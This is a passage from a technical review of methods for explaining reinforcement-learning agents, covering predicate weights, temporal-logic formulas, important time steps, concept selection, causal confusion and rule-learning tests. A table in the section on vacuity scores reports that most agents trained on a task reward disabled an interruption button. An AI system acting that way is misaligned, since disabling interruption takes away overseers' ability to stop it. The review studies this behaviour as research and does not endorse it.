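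In the *Connect 4* example, the method selected four moves, three of which helped to set up the winning diagonal. But the predicates soon became too specific to be useful. The second new predicate described the exact position on the board, and the next two moves selected each scored just 0.003. In *Frozen Lake*, the method went from "the agent reaches the goal" to "the agent is 13 steps from its starting point", and then to a predicate that fixed the agent's current cell, its previous cell and a nearby hole. None of the four actions before that had a positive score, so calling the highest-scoring one important means little.

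With SERLfD, people have to write predicates such as block_at_yellow in advance. Backward HXP can build similar intermediate goals from state features, but the user still has to supply the final goal. The method also requires the exact probabilities of each action's outcomes, which a designer knows for a simulated lake but rarely for a real robot.

### Decision trees that predict success

Finding out when an agent tends to succeed requires comparing many trajectories. *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2020) does this with decision trees, which sort cases using a series of simple tests, such as whether the goal is closer than the opponent.

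The learning algorithm chooses the question that makes the resulting groups as uniform as possible. A common measure of how mixed a group is, which Acharya and colleagues also use, is the Gini impurity. For a group in which a fraction p of attempts succeeded, it is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

This is 0 if all the attempts had the same outcome and 0.5 if half of them succeeded.

Suppose a block-pushing robot always takes the block to L2 and the ring to L1. It succeeds when L2 is yellow and fails when L1 is yellow, so if the layouts are equally common, the impurity over all its attempts is 0.5. Asking whether the ring starts to the left of the block would probably leave both groups evenly mixed. But if the vocabulary includes yellow_is_L1, asking whether L1 is yellow reduces the impurity to 0. In the resulting tree, the robot fails whenever L1 is yellow, which strongly suggests that it chooses destinations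 by location rather than color.

Acharya and colleagues tested their method in an 8 × 8 grid world where an agent tries to collect three fuel pods and reach a goal while an opponent chases it. A program calculated 132 features of each state, including the distances between objects and comparisons of those distances. One tree used the features of the starting state to predict whether the agent would succeed. Another used the features at each step to predict the agent's current strategy, such as heading for the nearest fuel pod.

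The strategy labels came from "milestones" that the researchers defined. For example, if the next milestone the agent reached was the goal, every step leading up to it was labeled as heading for the goal. These labels describe where the agent ended up, but the agent may not have been planning to go there at the time.

| What the tree predicted | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 86.92% | 65.86% |
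| Strategy | 78.36% | 43.62% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. If 85 per cent of attempts succeed, a tree that always predicts success has 85 per cent accuracy but only 50 per cent balanced accuracy. The lower figures in the table show that the trees did worse on the rarer outcomes and strategies. This is a serious weakness if failures are rare and people want to use the trees to learn when an agent fails.

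The researchers also trained trees on imagined trajectories, generated by a neural network that predicts what will happen next in the grid world. These trees were only 1 to 3 percentage points less accurate on real test data, but the strategy tree arranged its conditions differently. So two trees can predict an agent's behaviour about equally well and still give different explanations of it.

### Predicates over time

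A predicate describes one moment, but success can depend on the order of events or on something never happening. *Temporal logic* extends predicates with operators that refer to time. In the table, φ and ψ can be predicates or longer formulas, and ¬ means "not".

| Formula | Meaning | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ is true at the next step | X is_block_pushed: the block counts as pushed one step from now |
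| F φ (eventually) | φ is true now or at some later step | F block_at_yellow: the block gets to the yellow region |
| G φ (always) | φ is true now and at every later step | G ¬block_off_table: the block never falls off the table |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that | ¬ring_at_blue U block_at_yellow: the ring stays out of the blue region until the block is in the yellow one |

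The operators can be combined. If a and b are places and ∧ means "and", F(a ∧ F b) means that the agent visits a and is at b then or later. F G a means that the agent eventually reaches a and stays there forever, while G F a means that it keeps returning to a.

The last two formulas make most sense for behaviour that never ends. For trajectories with a last step, *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses definitions that look only at the remaining steps. X φ is always false at the last step because there is no next step.

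### Formulas that separate good strategies from bad ones

*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) uses these operators to describe how two groups of strategies differ. A good strategy can fail through bad luck, so the formulas also include probabilities. For example, P>0.9[F a] means the agent reaches a with probability above 0.9.

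Their tool, PriTL, needs a *Markov chain* for each strategy, which lists all the states the agent can be in and the probabilities of moving from one to another. People label each strategy as good or bad, and PriTL then searches for a formula:

1. It generates temporal formulas in order of length, starting with the shortest, and skips those that mean the same as one it already has.
2. For each formula, it calculates the exact probability that each strategy will satisfy it.
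3. It compares the lowest probability among the good strategies with the highest among the bad ones. If the good strategies are ahead by more than 0.05, it accepts the formula and puts the threshold halfway between the two values.
4. If no single formula works, it combines promising ones with "and" or "or".

Suppose every good strategy avoids holes with probability at least 0.95 and every bad strategy does so with probability at most 0.57. PriTL would then return P>0.76[G ¬hole].

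Roy and colleagues tested it on a version of *Frozen Lake* with two campsites, a and b. For each comparison in the table, they used ten good and ten bad strategies, which they had trained on different tasks.

| Task for the good strategies | Task for the bad strategies | What PriTL found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a and avoid holes | Reach a | P>0.76[G ¬hole] | 1.77 s |
| Reach a, stay there and avoid holes | Reach a and avoid holes | P>0.49[F G a] and P>0.49[G F a], as alternatives | 4.93 s |
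| Reach both a and b and avoid holes | Reach only one of them and avoid holes | P>0.5[F a] ∧ P>0.99[F b] | 24.1 s |

The first formula doesn't mention campsite a, because both groups had learned to reach it. The formula correctly describes how the groups differ, but it would describe the task poorly, since an agent could satisfy it by standing still on safe ice.

In the second comparison, PriTL found two formulas that separated the groups equally well. The good strategies stay at a, so they satisfy both "stays at a" and "keeps returning to a". The demonstrations with colours and places were ambiguous in the same way, but PriTL returns both formulas, so the user can see that the examples fit either one. SERLfD returns one set of weights, even if another would fit the data equally well.

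The result can also depend on the number of examples. In another test, where the task was to visit a and then b, Roy and colleagues compared good strategies with weaker ones. From ten strategies, PriTL learned only that the good ones reach b with a high probability, but from larger samples it learned that they reach both a and b. Neither formula includes the order, presumably because a shorter description was enough to tell the groups apart.

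PriTL searches systematically, and Roy and colleagues prove that it will find a shortest suitable formula if one exists within the limits on length, complexity and difference in probability. But it needs a complete Markov chain for every strategy. In *Frozen Lake*, the chains for each comparison had about 900 to 3,200 states in total. A robot arm moves continuously, so its states can't all be listed, and somebody would first have to build a simplified model of its behaviour.

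### Conditions that never come up

An agent can satisfy a formula without ever facing the situation it describes. Bacchiani gives an example from *Frozen Lake* in which the agent must reach the goal, avoid holes and obey the rule

G(act → F reset)

which means that whenever the agent visits a cell labelled "act", it must visit "reset" then or later. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through "act" and later through "reset", while the other avoids "act" altogether. Both satisfy the rule, but only the first provides any evidence that the agent resets when it should.

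Bacchiani distinguishes them by checking whether a successful path would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible. The rule would then require the agent never to visit "act". The second path passes this stricter test, so the part of the rule about resetting had no effect on it. The first path fails because it needed the reset. If an agent took the second path in three quarters of its successful attempts and the first in the rest, its *vacuity score* for "reset" would be 0.75.

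The same problem can affect formulas that separate good agents from bad ones. Suppose the good block-pushing robots never put the block in the blue region, while the bad ones sometimes do and leave it there. The formula G(block_at_blue → F block_at_yellow) separates the two groups, but the good robots satisfy it only because they never put the block in blue. The formula suggests that they would correct this mistake, which we don't know. PriTL's preference for short formulas would help here, because G ¬block_at_blue is shorter and describes what the good robots actually did.

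### Which moments predict the result

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) looks for the time steps in a game that best predict its final reward, and doesn't use predicates. It needs only records of the states, actions and rewards, so it also works if nobody can inspect the agent's network.

EDGE trains a separate model to predict the final reward. A neural network first processes the sequence of states and actions. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, then takes account of similarities between time steps and between whole episodes, and produces a number f for each step. The predicted reward is a weighted sum of these numbers:

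predicted reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

EDGE's weights show how important each time step is. Its weighted sum adds up the steps of an episode, whereas SERLfD's adds up the predicates in one state. In the standard version of EDGE, the weights are the same for all episodes. To explain a particular episode, EDGE can also mark steps that are closely correlated with the important ones.

In the video game *Pong*, EDGE highlighted the moments when a winning agent hit the ball into a corner that its opponent could barely reach. When the agent lost, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, in which it missed the ball. Missing the ball reliably predicts losing a point, but the mistake that caused the miss may have come earlier, when the agent moved to the wrong place.

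Guo and colleagues tested the importance of the selected steps by changing what the agent did. They replayed a game up to the start of the longest uninterrupted run of important steps, replaced the actions in that run with random ones and let the agent finish the game. The score for the explanation was

log(length of the run / length of the game) − log(change in reward / largest possible change)

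A lower score is better, since it means changing a short part of the game had a large effect on the result. For example, if the run makes up 10 per cent of the game and the reward changes by 80 per cent of the maximum, the score is about −2.1. EDGE scored better than the other methods in all three games.

In another experiment, the researchers used EDGE to identify the 30 steps that were most often important, then made the agent act randomly at those steps in new games. In *Pong*, this lowered its win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points when other methods chose the steps. In the two other games, EDGE was only slightly better than the best alternative.

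The important steps can also help improve an agent. Guo and colleagues replayed lost games with random actions at five important steps and saved any actions that turned a loss into a win. When the agent used these actions in similar situations, its win rate rose by 1 to 3 percentage points. They had more success with an agent whose opponent won by deliberately falling over, which confused the agent. Hiding the opponent at the important steps raised the agent's win rate by 35 percentage points.

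These tests are interventions, so they provide better evidence about the agent than a model that only predicts rewards well. They show that the agent's actions at certain moments affect the result, but not which facts about those moments the agent responds to. In *Pong*, the researchers worked out from the images that the agent had been out of position.

### What each method needs and explains

The methods differ in how much someone has to know about the agent and its environment before using them.

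| Method | What it returns | What it needs | What it mainly explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERLfD | A weight for each predicate | Demonstrations, predicate classifiers, practice attempts and their outcomes | The task |
| Missing preconditions | A predicate that was false when an action failed | A simulator and predicate classifiers | The rules of the environment |
| HXP | A score for each past action | The policy, exact transition probabilities and a predicate chosen by the user | An episode |
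| Outcome and strategy trees | Conditions that predict success or a strategy | Recorded trajectories, features and labels | The policy |
| PriTL | A temporal formula | A Markov chain for each strategy, predicates and labels for good and bad strategies | A difference between policies |
| EDGE | Important time steps | Recorded states, actions and rewards | An episode, or the policy's typical episodes |

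The robot that always takes the block to L2 shows why these differences matter. If L2 is yellow and a user asks why the robot doesn't take the block to L1, the search for missing preconditions could return the explanation that the task requires block_at_yellow, which is true but isn't why the robot went to L2. HXP would probably give most of the robot's small pushes a score near zero, because the policy would still bring the block back towards L2 after any single different push. EDGE might highlight when the block enters a region, without indicating whether the colour or the place matters.

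The outcome tree could reveal the robot's habit if someone had included yellow_is_L1 among the features and recorded attempts with both layouts. PriTL could compare this robot with one that goes by colour and always succeeds. If both layouts were equally common, the probability of F block_at_yellow would be 1 for the robot that goes by colour and 0.5 for the other, so PriTL could return P>0.75[F block_at_yellow]. The user would learn from this formula that the better robot gets the block to the yellow region more often, but would still have to work out that the other robot was going by place.

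## Does a predicate that separates success from failure explain the decision?

A predicate can separate successful attempts from failed ones without affecting the agent's decisions. For the robot that always takes the block to L2, block_at_yellow is true in every successful attempt and false in every failed one, although colour has no effect on what the robot does. SERLfD would likely give this predicate a high weight, which would correctly describe what the task requires but misrepresent how the robot decides.

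### Different weights with the same score

The weights are also less certain than they look, because SERLfD's training loss depends on them only through the score. The colour weights (0.8, 0.1) and the location weights (0.1, 0.8) give the same score whenever block_at_yellow and block_at_L1 are both true or both false, so only episodes with the colours swapped can distinguish them.

But the robot's full vocabulary also contains block_at_blue and block_at_L2, and this creates an ambiguity that no arrangement of colours can remove. The block is in one of the two colours exactly when it is in one of the two places, so the truth values always satisfy

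block_at_yellow + block_at_blue = block_at_L1 + block_at_L2

Both sides equal −2 when the block is outside the regions and 0 when it is inside one. Adding a number to both colour weights and subtracting it from both place weights therefore leaves every score unchanged. The table shows two sets of weights related in this way.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of block_at_yellow | 0.8 | 0 |
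| Weight of block_at_blue | 0 | −0.8 |
| Weight of block_at_L1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weight of block_at_L2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Score with the block in the yellow region | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score with the block in the blue region | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Score with the block outside both regions | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The first set favours getting the block into the yellow region. The second favours getting it into either place unless that place is blue, which has the same effect. But someone who reads the weights as degrees of relevance would conclude from the first set that yellow matters and from the second that it doesn't.

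SERLfD's weights can also change from state to state, so many more sets of weights can produce the same score. For any score function h and any predicate p, setting the weight of p to h(s)p(s) and every other weight to zero leaves the score unchanged, because p(s) is either 1 or −1 and its square is 1. In principle, SE-Net could therefore attribute the whole task to is_ring_pushed.

In practice, the network probably can't use all this freedom, because the weights would have to jump whenever certain predicates changed, and neural networks tend to learn gradual functions more easily. If the weights hardly change while the block crosses the edge of a region, the jump in the score must come from the predicates that changed. This determines the sum of those predicates' weights, but not how that sum is divided between a colour predicate and a place predicate, since one of each always changes at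 the same moment.

Two small changes to the method, neither of which is in the published loss, would narrow the choice of weights. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights would favour the first set in the table, whose absolute values add up to 0.8 rather than 2.4. A ban on negative weights would exclude the second set.

This analysis is based on the equations that Zha and colleagues published, and it is not known how much it matters in their trained robots. One could find out by training several copies of SE-Net on the same recorded attempts, from different random starting points, and comparing how they rank the predicates.

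### Identical behaviour with different rankings

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) did a similar experiment on policies in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They computed an optimal way for a simulated taxi to complete five jobs without running out of fuel, then trained 100 neural networks to copy it, using the same data and changing only the random seed. For each network, they worked out every state the taxi could reach and what it would do there. For 82 of the networks, the behaviour was identical and the taxi was certain to complete its five jobs.

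The researchers also ranked the taxi's ten input features by how strongly a small change in each would affect the network's output. These rankings differed among the 82 networks. Fuel came second in some and third in others, and the taxi's horizontal position ranged from second to fourth. Gross and colleagues conclude that explanations of such policies are "underdetermined", because several fit the same behaviour.

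Five networks that had behaved identically with five jobs had success probabilities of 0, 0, 18, 94 and 100 per cent with seven jobs. They evidently hadn't learned the same rule, although watching them on the original task couldn't have revealed this. The experiment doesn't establish that the rankings were correct, because Gross and colleagues did not check whether a network's ranking predicted how well it would perform with more jobs.

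### Predicates that accompany success

Even if the data determined the weights exactly, a heavily weighted predicate could be a side effect of the decision. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a driving model that learns from images of the windscreen and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The model learns to brake only when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking and not its cause. A second model, given the same images with the dashboard masked out, can't use this shortcut.

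De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) named this problem "causal misidentification" in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* and found that it can make a learner perform worse when given more information. Zha and colleagues cite the paper as an earlier approach to ambiguous demonstrations.

Suppose a driving attempt succeeds if the car stops in time for a pedestrian. The predicate brake_light_on would then be true near the end of most successes and false in many failures, so a comparison of the two would give it a high weight. The weight would be high both for a car that brakes because it sees the light and for a car that watches the road, where the light is only a by-product of braking.

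*CUPID* (2025) reports a similar case with a real robot, which had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Its failures came from demonstrations that combined horizontal pulling with a white background. Demo-SCORE, a method that trains classifiers to tell failed states from successful ones, appears to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was merely present when they occurred. The researchers traced the failures to particular demonstrations, rebalanced the training data accordingly and reached a success rate of 84 per cent.

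Demo-SCORE's classifiers serve much the same purpose as SERLfD's discriminator. The result suggests that a vocabulary containing book_stacked but no predicate for the background would produce a plausible report that gives the wrong reason. Adding background_white would at least make it possible to report the right reason, though the classifier might still rely on book_stacked.

The opposite mismatch can also occur, where a report names the true goal but the agent pursues something else. In the video game *CoinRun*, the coin is always on the right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin. A predicate for touching the coin would be true in every success, but moving the coin would show that the agent had just been running right.

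More data of the same kind may not help. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes networks that learned reward functions from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. On three tasks, the learned rewards predicted new choices accurately, but agents that maximised them behaved poorly, even when the networks were trained on large amounts of data. SERLfD's discriminator could likewise classify attempts accurately while relying on the wrong predicates.

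Variation that separates the candidate reasons helps, as swapping the colours does. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) tested models that had to learn how a robot should behave around a laptop. In one scenario, people's corrections to the robot's movements left it unclear whether the laptop or something else mattered. All the models learned from these corrections to respond to the area where the laptop and a cup had originally stood, rather than to the laptop itself, repeating the robot's confusion between objects and places.

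Researchers still lack a general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several versions of the problem, including driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and robots that follow the camera angle instead of their instructions. Each has needed its own fix, except when the robot could keep asking an expert what to do, which is expensive.

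### Why querying the policy may not settle it

The Shapley values of Beechey and colleagues explain the policy's action probabilities instead of the outcome. This might avoid side effects, but the result depends on how the method fills in the information it hides from the agent.

Suppose the colours are fixed, so that L2 is always yellow, and the robot uses only the place to choose its action. A common way to calculate Shapley values fills in the hidden feature with a value that usually accompanies the visible one. When only the colour is visible, it determines the place, which determines the robot's action. Colour and place therefore each receive half the credit, although the robot never uses colour.

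An alternative is to fill in each feature independently of the others. Colour then correctly gets a value of zero, but the calculation relies on impossible situations, such as a yellow region that isn't at L2. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the first version. Its values show which information the behaviour depends on, including information that reaches the agent through another feature.

They also separate explanations of behaviour from explanations of predictions. Even if the car in their example follows only the direction on the road sign, an observer can use the distance to predict how the journey will go. SERLfD's discriminator is like this observer, because its formula includes the probability of the robot's action but not which state features produced it.

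### Predicates that are always true

A comparison of successes and failures can also miss something the agent depends on. Suppose the block stays upright throughout every recorded attempt, successful or not. The robot has learned to push at a height that suits an upright block, and it would lower its gripper if the block were lying flat. The predicate block_upright would then drive the robot's decision, but it could not separate successes from failures because it is true in all of them.

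In SERLfD, a constant weight on this predicate would cancel out of the shaped reward. A weight of 0.5, for example, adds 0.5 to the score both before and after a step. Raising or lowering the weight would therefore not reduce the loss.

If the weight varies between states, the opposite error is possible. The predicate is always 1, so its full weight counts toward the score, and SE-Net could use that weight to represent anything about the state. For example, the weight could rise as the gripper approached the block. A viewer would think block_upright was becoming more important, when the weight was tracking the gripper's distance from the block.

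The taxi networks may contain a related case. The feature "done" ranks first in every network that Gross and colleagues list. It records whether the episode is over, so it is presumably false whenever the taxi still has a decision to make. The networks' outputs can be very sensitive to this feature, but that sensitivity would not explain why the taxi turned left at one corner and right at another.

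### Conditions that never come up

A predicate may also belong to a rule that an agent satisfies without ever having to act on it. In the *Frozen Lake* example of Bacchiani, one of two equally successful paths avoids "act", so it would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible. The vacuity score measures how common such successes are:

V = 1 − P(the path would fail if "reset" were impossible, given that it satisfies the original formula)

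A score of 1 means the clause made no difference to any successful attempt, and a score of 0 means every success depended on it.

A score may be high only because the map offers no good route through "act", so Bacchiani also calculates the lowest score that any successful policy could have. In *Frozen Lake* this minimum is 0, so if an agent never exercises the clause, the cause is its training and not the map.

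Bacchiani trained agents 50 times with each of three rewards. The first was the ordinary task reward. The second was given only at the end of an attempt, if the agent had satisfied the formula. The third added potential-based shaping to the second. The successful agents all had the same task return, but those trained with the second reward had vacuity scores 0.237 higher on average than similar policies. Shaping lowered the scores by 0.165, and the ordinary reward had no clear effect. The choice of reward thus influenced whether agents ever exercised the reset clause.

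Other environments gave different answers, some of which appear in the table.

| Environment | What the agents did | What accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi with a maintenance rule | All avoided the situation that would require maintenance | An easy way around the rule |
| Office deliveries | Some collected coffee first and others mail, with equal success | No clear effect of the reward |
| Robot with an interruption button | With the task reward, 47 of 50 disabled the button; with the two formula rewards, none did | A conflict between the task reward and the formula |
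| Grid with colours to visit in order | With shaping, 28 of 28 learned to satisfy the formula; with the other rewards, none of 28 did | The difficulty of learning without shaping |

These calculations are exact because the environments are small enough for a program to go through every state. For a robot arm, the program would have to estimate Bacchiani's scores from sampled attempts.

### Why removing a clause and retraining can mislead

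One way to test whether a clause influenced an agent is to remove or weaken the clause, train a new agent and compare the two agents. Bacchiani proves that this test can fail even when nothing goes wrong in training.

If dropping a clause from a formula weakens it, any path that satisfies the full formula also satisfies the weaker one. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the agent satisfies its formula, and some policy always satisfies the full one. That policy earns the maximum reward under both formulas. Training can therefore produce the same agent with or without the clause. If it produces different agents, the difference may only reflect which optimal policy each run happened to find.

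Bacchiani's form of shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal. Only the potentials at the start and end of an attempt affect the return, and the final potential is higher if the agent satisfied the formula than if it didn't. The expected return is therefore a constant plus a positive multiple of the probability of satisfying the formula.

Bacchiani also tested a comparison that avoids the problem. One group of agents had to visit "act" and the other had to avoid it, so no policy could be perfect for both. All 50 runs in each group learned their objective, and the two groups visited clearly different states. An experiment can therefore measure how training objectives influence behaviour, provided the objectives conflict.

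This difficulty is common. Bacchiani examined 173 published task specifications with 4,526 parts that a researcher might try to weaken. Only 631 of those parts passed basic checks, such as whether weakening one part produced the same formula as weakening another.

The same reasoning applies to a predicate vocabulary. If block_at_yellow were deleted from SERLfD's vocabulary and the robot retrained, a policy that relies on colour would still be optimal for the task reward, and the robot could still detect the colours from its raw input. So unchanged behaviour would not prove that the predicate was irrelevant before the deletion.

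### What a good decision depends on

Raman and colleagues look for concepts that distinguish states requiring different actions, rather than states leading to different outcomes. They define the Q-distance between two states as the largest difference in their Q-values over all actions. The abstraction error ε is the largest Q-distance between states that a set of concepts doesn't distinguish, and the loss in return is at most 2ε/(1−γ)².

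Their example has four states arranged in a loop. In each state, the agent can move left, move right or stay. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3, and 0 otherwise. It may use only one of two concepts. The first, "even", separates states 2 and 4 from states 1 and 3. The second, "divisible by three", separates state 3 from the rest.

The published results follow if γ is 0.9 and the agent is equally likely to start in any state. With the concept "even", the agent can stay in odd states, each worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and leave even states, each worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The average is 9.5, the best possible.

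With the predicate "divisible by three", the agent has to take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. Its best choice is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3.

| Starting state | Value with "even" | Value with "divisible by three", moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.07 |

Raman and colleagues round the second average to 9.1. The agent loses reward because it leaves state 1 when it should stay there.

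The abstraction error is 0 for "even", since states with the same parity have identical Q values. For "divisible by three" it is 1.9, because staying is worth 10 in state 1 and only 8.1 in state 2. The bound on the loss is then 2 × 1.9/0.01 = 380, whereas the largest actual loss is 0.9. The error is lower for the better concept here, but the bound is far too loose to predict the loss from choosing the worse one.

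### Selecting concepts automatically

Raman and colleagues turn their criterion into an algorithm called Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), which picks at most k concepts from a list of candidates:

1. It trains a reference policy that doesn't use the concepts, and estimates the Q value of each action.
2. It runs this policy and records the states it visits. States that agree on every candidate concept count as one.
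3. For each pair of states, it calculates the Q-distance and checks whether the reference policy acts differently in them.
4. It searches for the set of concepts with the smallest total Q-distance between states that the set can't tell apart. The set must also separate at least 75 per cent of the pairs in which the policy acts differently.
5. It trains a new policy that receives only the selected concepts.

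Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. In the experiments, the search still took less than ten minutes, partly because agents visit few of the possible combinations. In *Pong*, 228 concepts could produce 2²²⁸ combinations, but 200,000 steps of play produced only 1,951.

Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the set with the smallest abstraction error if it separates pairs of states strictly in order of their Q-distance. They dropped that requirement in the experiments because it was too restrictive and lowered performance, so the proof does not cover the version they tested.

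The experiments compared DRS with random selection, with choosing the concepts that vary most, and with a greedy method that looks for concepts linked to Q values. Each method could keep a quarter of the candidate concepts. With perfect detectors, DRS did best in four of five environments, beating the best alternative by 159 per cent in balancing a pole on a cart, 44 per cent in controlling blood glucose, 28 per cent in a grid world with a key and a door, and 5 per cent in *Boxing*. It did poorly in *Pong*.

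In the grid world, DRS usually selected three of the four concepts that describe which way the agent is facing. The greedy method and the variation-based method selected none of them. An agent needs its direction to choose between turning and walking forward, so DRS's selection makes sense even to someone who hasn't seen the Q values.

Imperfect detectors can make different states look alike. If two states differ in one concept and its detector is right with probability δ in each state, the two readings still differ with probability δ² + (1−δ)², which is about 0.91 at 95 per cent accuracy and 0.75 at 85 per cent. A second algorithm, DRS-log, takes these probabilities into account. With imperfect detectors, DRS and DRS-log matched or came close to the best alternative in all four environments, including *Pong*. In the pole-balancing task, they were at least 58 per cent better.

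Raman and colleagues also applied DRS to a set of bird photographs with 312 concepts, from which earlier researchers had chosen 112 by hand. DRS and the simple method that looks for variation both selected those same 112, so this result is no special evidence for decision-relevance.

### What decision-relevance leaves open

DRS selects concepts that are useful for making good decisions, but a particular agent may not use them. The Q values come from the reference policy, and the agent being explained could reach its decisions differently.

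The criterion can reveal little about an existing agent, as the example of the robot with fixed colours shows. If L2 is always yellow, block_at_yellow and block_at_L2 have the same value in every state. Both predicates separate the same pairs of states, so DRS cannot distinguish between them. Its analysis would be the same whether the robot used colour or location to decide.

Using the robot's own Q values and actions instead of the reference policy's would not help, because the two robots take the same actions and get the same returns as long as the colours stay fixed. Like a comparison of successes with failures, DRS can't select block_upright if the block is upright in every state it has recorded, because the predicate doesn't separate any two of those states.

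A new policy that receives only the selected concepts has to base its decisions on them, but it may still ignore one, because DRS chooses the concepts before this policy exists. Zha and colleagues' robot receives raw positions and colours as well as predicates, so it could ignore every predicate.

### Explaining the task to a learner

One could reply to these objections that SERLfD does not need to explain the robot's decisions. Zha and colleagues say they aim to improve how agents learn from demonstrations, which requires the robot to work out what the human teacher wants. If the robot currently goes by place, a faithful report of that habit would not help it learn the task, but a high weight on block_at_yellow would, because the robot should be following that predicate. The weights should then reflect success-relevance, whether or not the predicate already drives the robot's decisions.

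The reply is good, and it fits the distinction that Beechey and colleagues draw between explaining behaviour and explaining outcomes. But it doesn't solve the problem of side effects, which can mislead a learner as easily as a reader. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the robot sees, a person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. Colour separates the good choices from the bad ones perfectly, and a robot that learns to prefer red will later choose a small red box over a large blue one.

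Their solution is to have the person state a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and a trainable network turns each trajectory into a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ = φ_reason + φ_rest, where φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

Training then pushes the network to account for the person's preference through φ_reason. In one version of the method, φ_rest must contribute the same reward to both trajectories, so it can't account for the preference.

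As a simplified example, suppose the first coordinate of φ is size and the second is redness. The large red box is (3, 4) and the small blue one is (1, 0). Either coordinate could explain the preference. If ψ points along the size coordinate, the preference has to come from the difference between 3 and 1, and redness must stop contributing to the reward.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks in which colour and size matched during training but not afterwards. The learned rewards then ranked new pairs of trajectories correctly up to 1.5 times as often as rewards from the baseline methods. A sentence from the teacher can thus identify which feature matters when comparisons between trajectories cannot. SERLfD requires less from the teacher, but its robot has to encounter the relevant failures before it can learn the same thing.

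Zha and colleagues go beyond the teaching interpretation when they write that the weights in the hardest robot task show what the robot "understands" and guide its subsequent behaviour. Those are claims about the robot, and a correct description of the task can't establish them. A teacher who sees a high weight on block_at_yellow knows that SE-Net has probably identified the goal. To find out whether the policy follows that goal, the teacher would still have to swap the colours and watch where the arm takes the block.

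## How can one test whether the stated predicates are the ones the agent uses?

Swapping the colours is a good test for the block-pushing robot because we already suspect it might confuse colours with places. For other agents, researchers need more general tests. They can compare an agent's report with its recorded actions, look for the predicates inside its network, or change something and see whether the agent acts differently. Only the last can show that a predicate drives decisions, but the other two are often easier and can rule out some bad explanations.

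### Comparing rules with recorded actions

If an agent acts on certain predicates, rules that use those predicates should reproduce its actions. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn such rules from recordings of trained agents. Inductive logic programming is a family of methods that search for logical rules to account for a set of examples. Here the search has four steps:

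1. The researchers record the states an agent visits and the action it takes in each one.
2. Hand-written functions translate each state into predicates that people have chosen.
3. Each recorded step becomes an example. The rules should produce the action the agent took and none of the actions it could have taken instead.
4. A program called ILASP searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

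In one test, two agents share a simulated warehouse and carry requested shelves to delivery points. A learned rule for one of them is

forward :- V1 <= 1; ego(n); good_shelf(north, V1)

which means "go forward if you are carrying nothing and there is a requested shelf at most one cell to the north".

To find out how well the rules match an agent, Veronese and colleagues calculate an *activation rate* for each action a:

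activation rate = (steps where the agent took a and the rules produced a) / (steps where the agent took a)

In the warehouse, the rate for the full rule set rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end. The rate for loading a shelf rose a lot, while those for moving and turning hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues point out that loading has one clear purpose, whereas an agent can turn right once or left three times with the same result.

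They take the rise as a sign that the explanations became more accurate. But even at the end, the rules failed to produce more than 70 per cent of the actions the agents took. The activation rate also doesn't show whether the rules produced a different action in those cases or none.

The activation rate has a more serious weakness, because it does not penalize rules for producing actions the agent did not take. Suppose an agent goes forward in 60 of 100 steps. The rule "always go forward" has an activation rate of 100 per cent. A rule that fires in 45 of those 60 steps, and in no others, has a rate of only 75 per cent, although it is much more informative about the agent. The score alone does not discourage rules like the first one, but the learning step does, because each example lists the actions the agent did not take.

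### Counting predicates in the rules

A second measure, *feature coverage*, is the share of the rules' conditions that mention a given predicate. One published set of ten warehouse rules contains 24 conditions, not counting numerical comparisons like V1 <= 1.

| What the predicate describes | Conditions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent is carrying | 10 | 42% |
| Requested shelves | 8 | 33% |
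| Delivery points | 3 | 12.5% |
| The other agent | 3 | 12.5% |

These shares depend on how the rules are written. A condition counts once, whether its rule applies at every second step or almost never, and different rules can often describe the same behaviour. Veronese and colleagues found that the wording of the two warehouse agents' rules differed by about the same amount throughout training, while for most actions the rules increasingly agreed on what to do in the same situation.

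If the colours are fixed, for example, ILASP could write the block-pushing robot's rules using either yellow or L2, and whichever it chose would get all the coverage.

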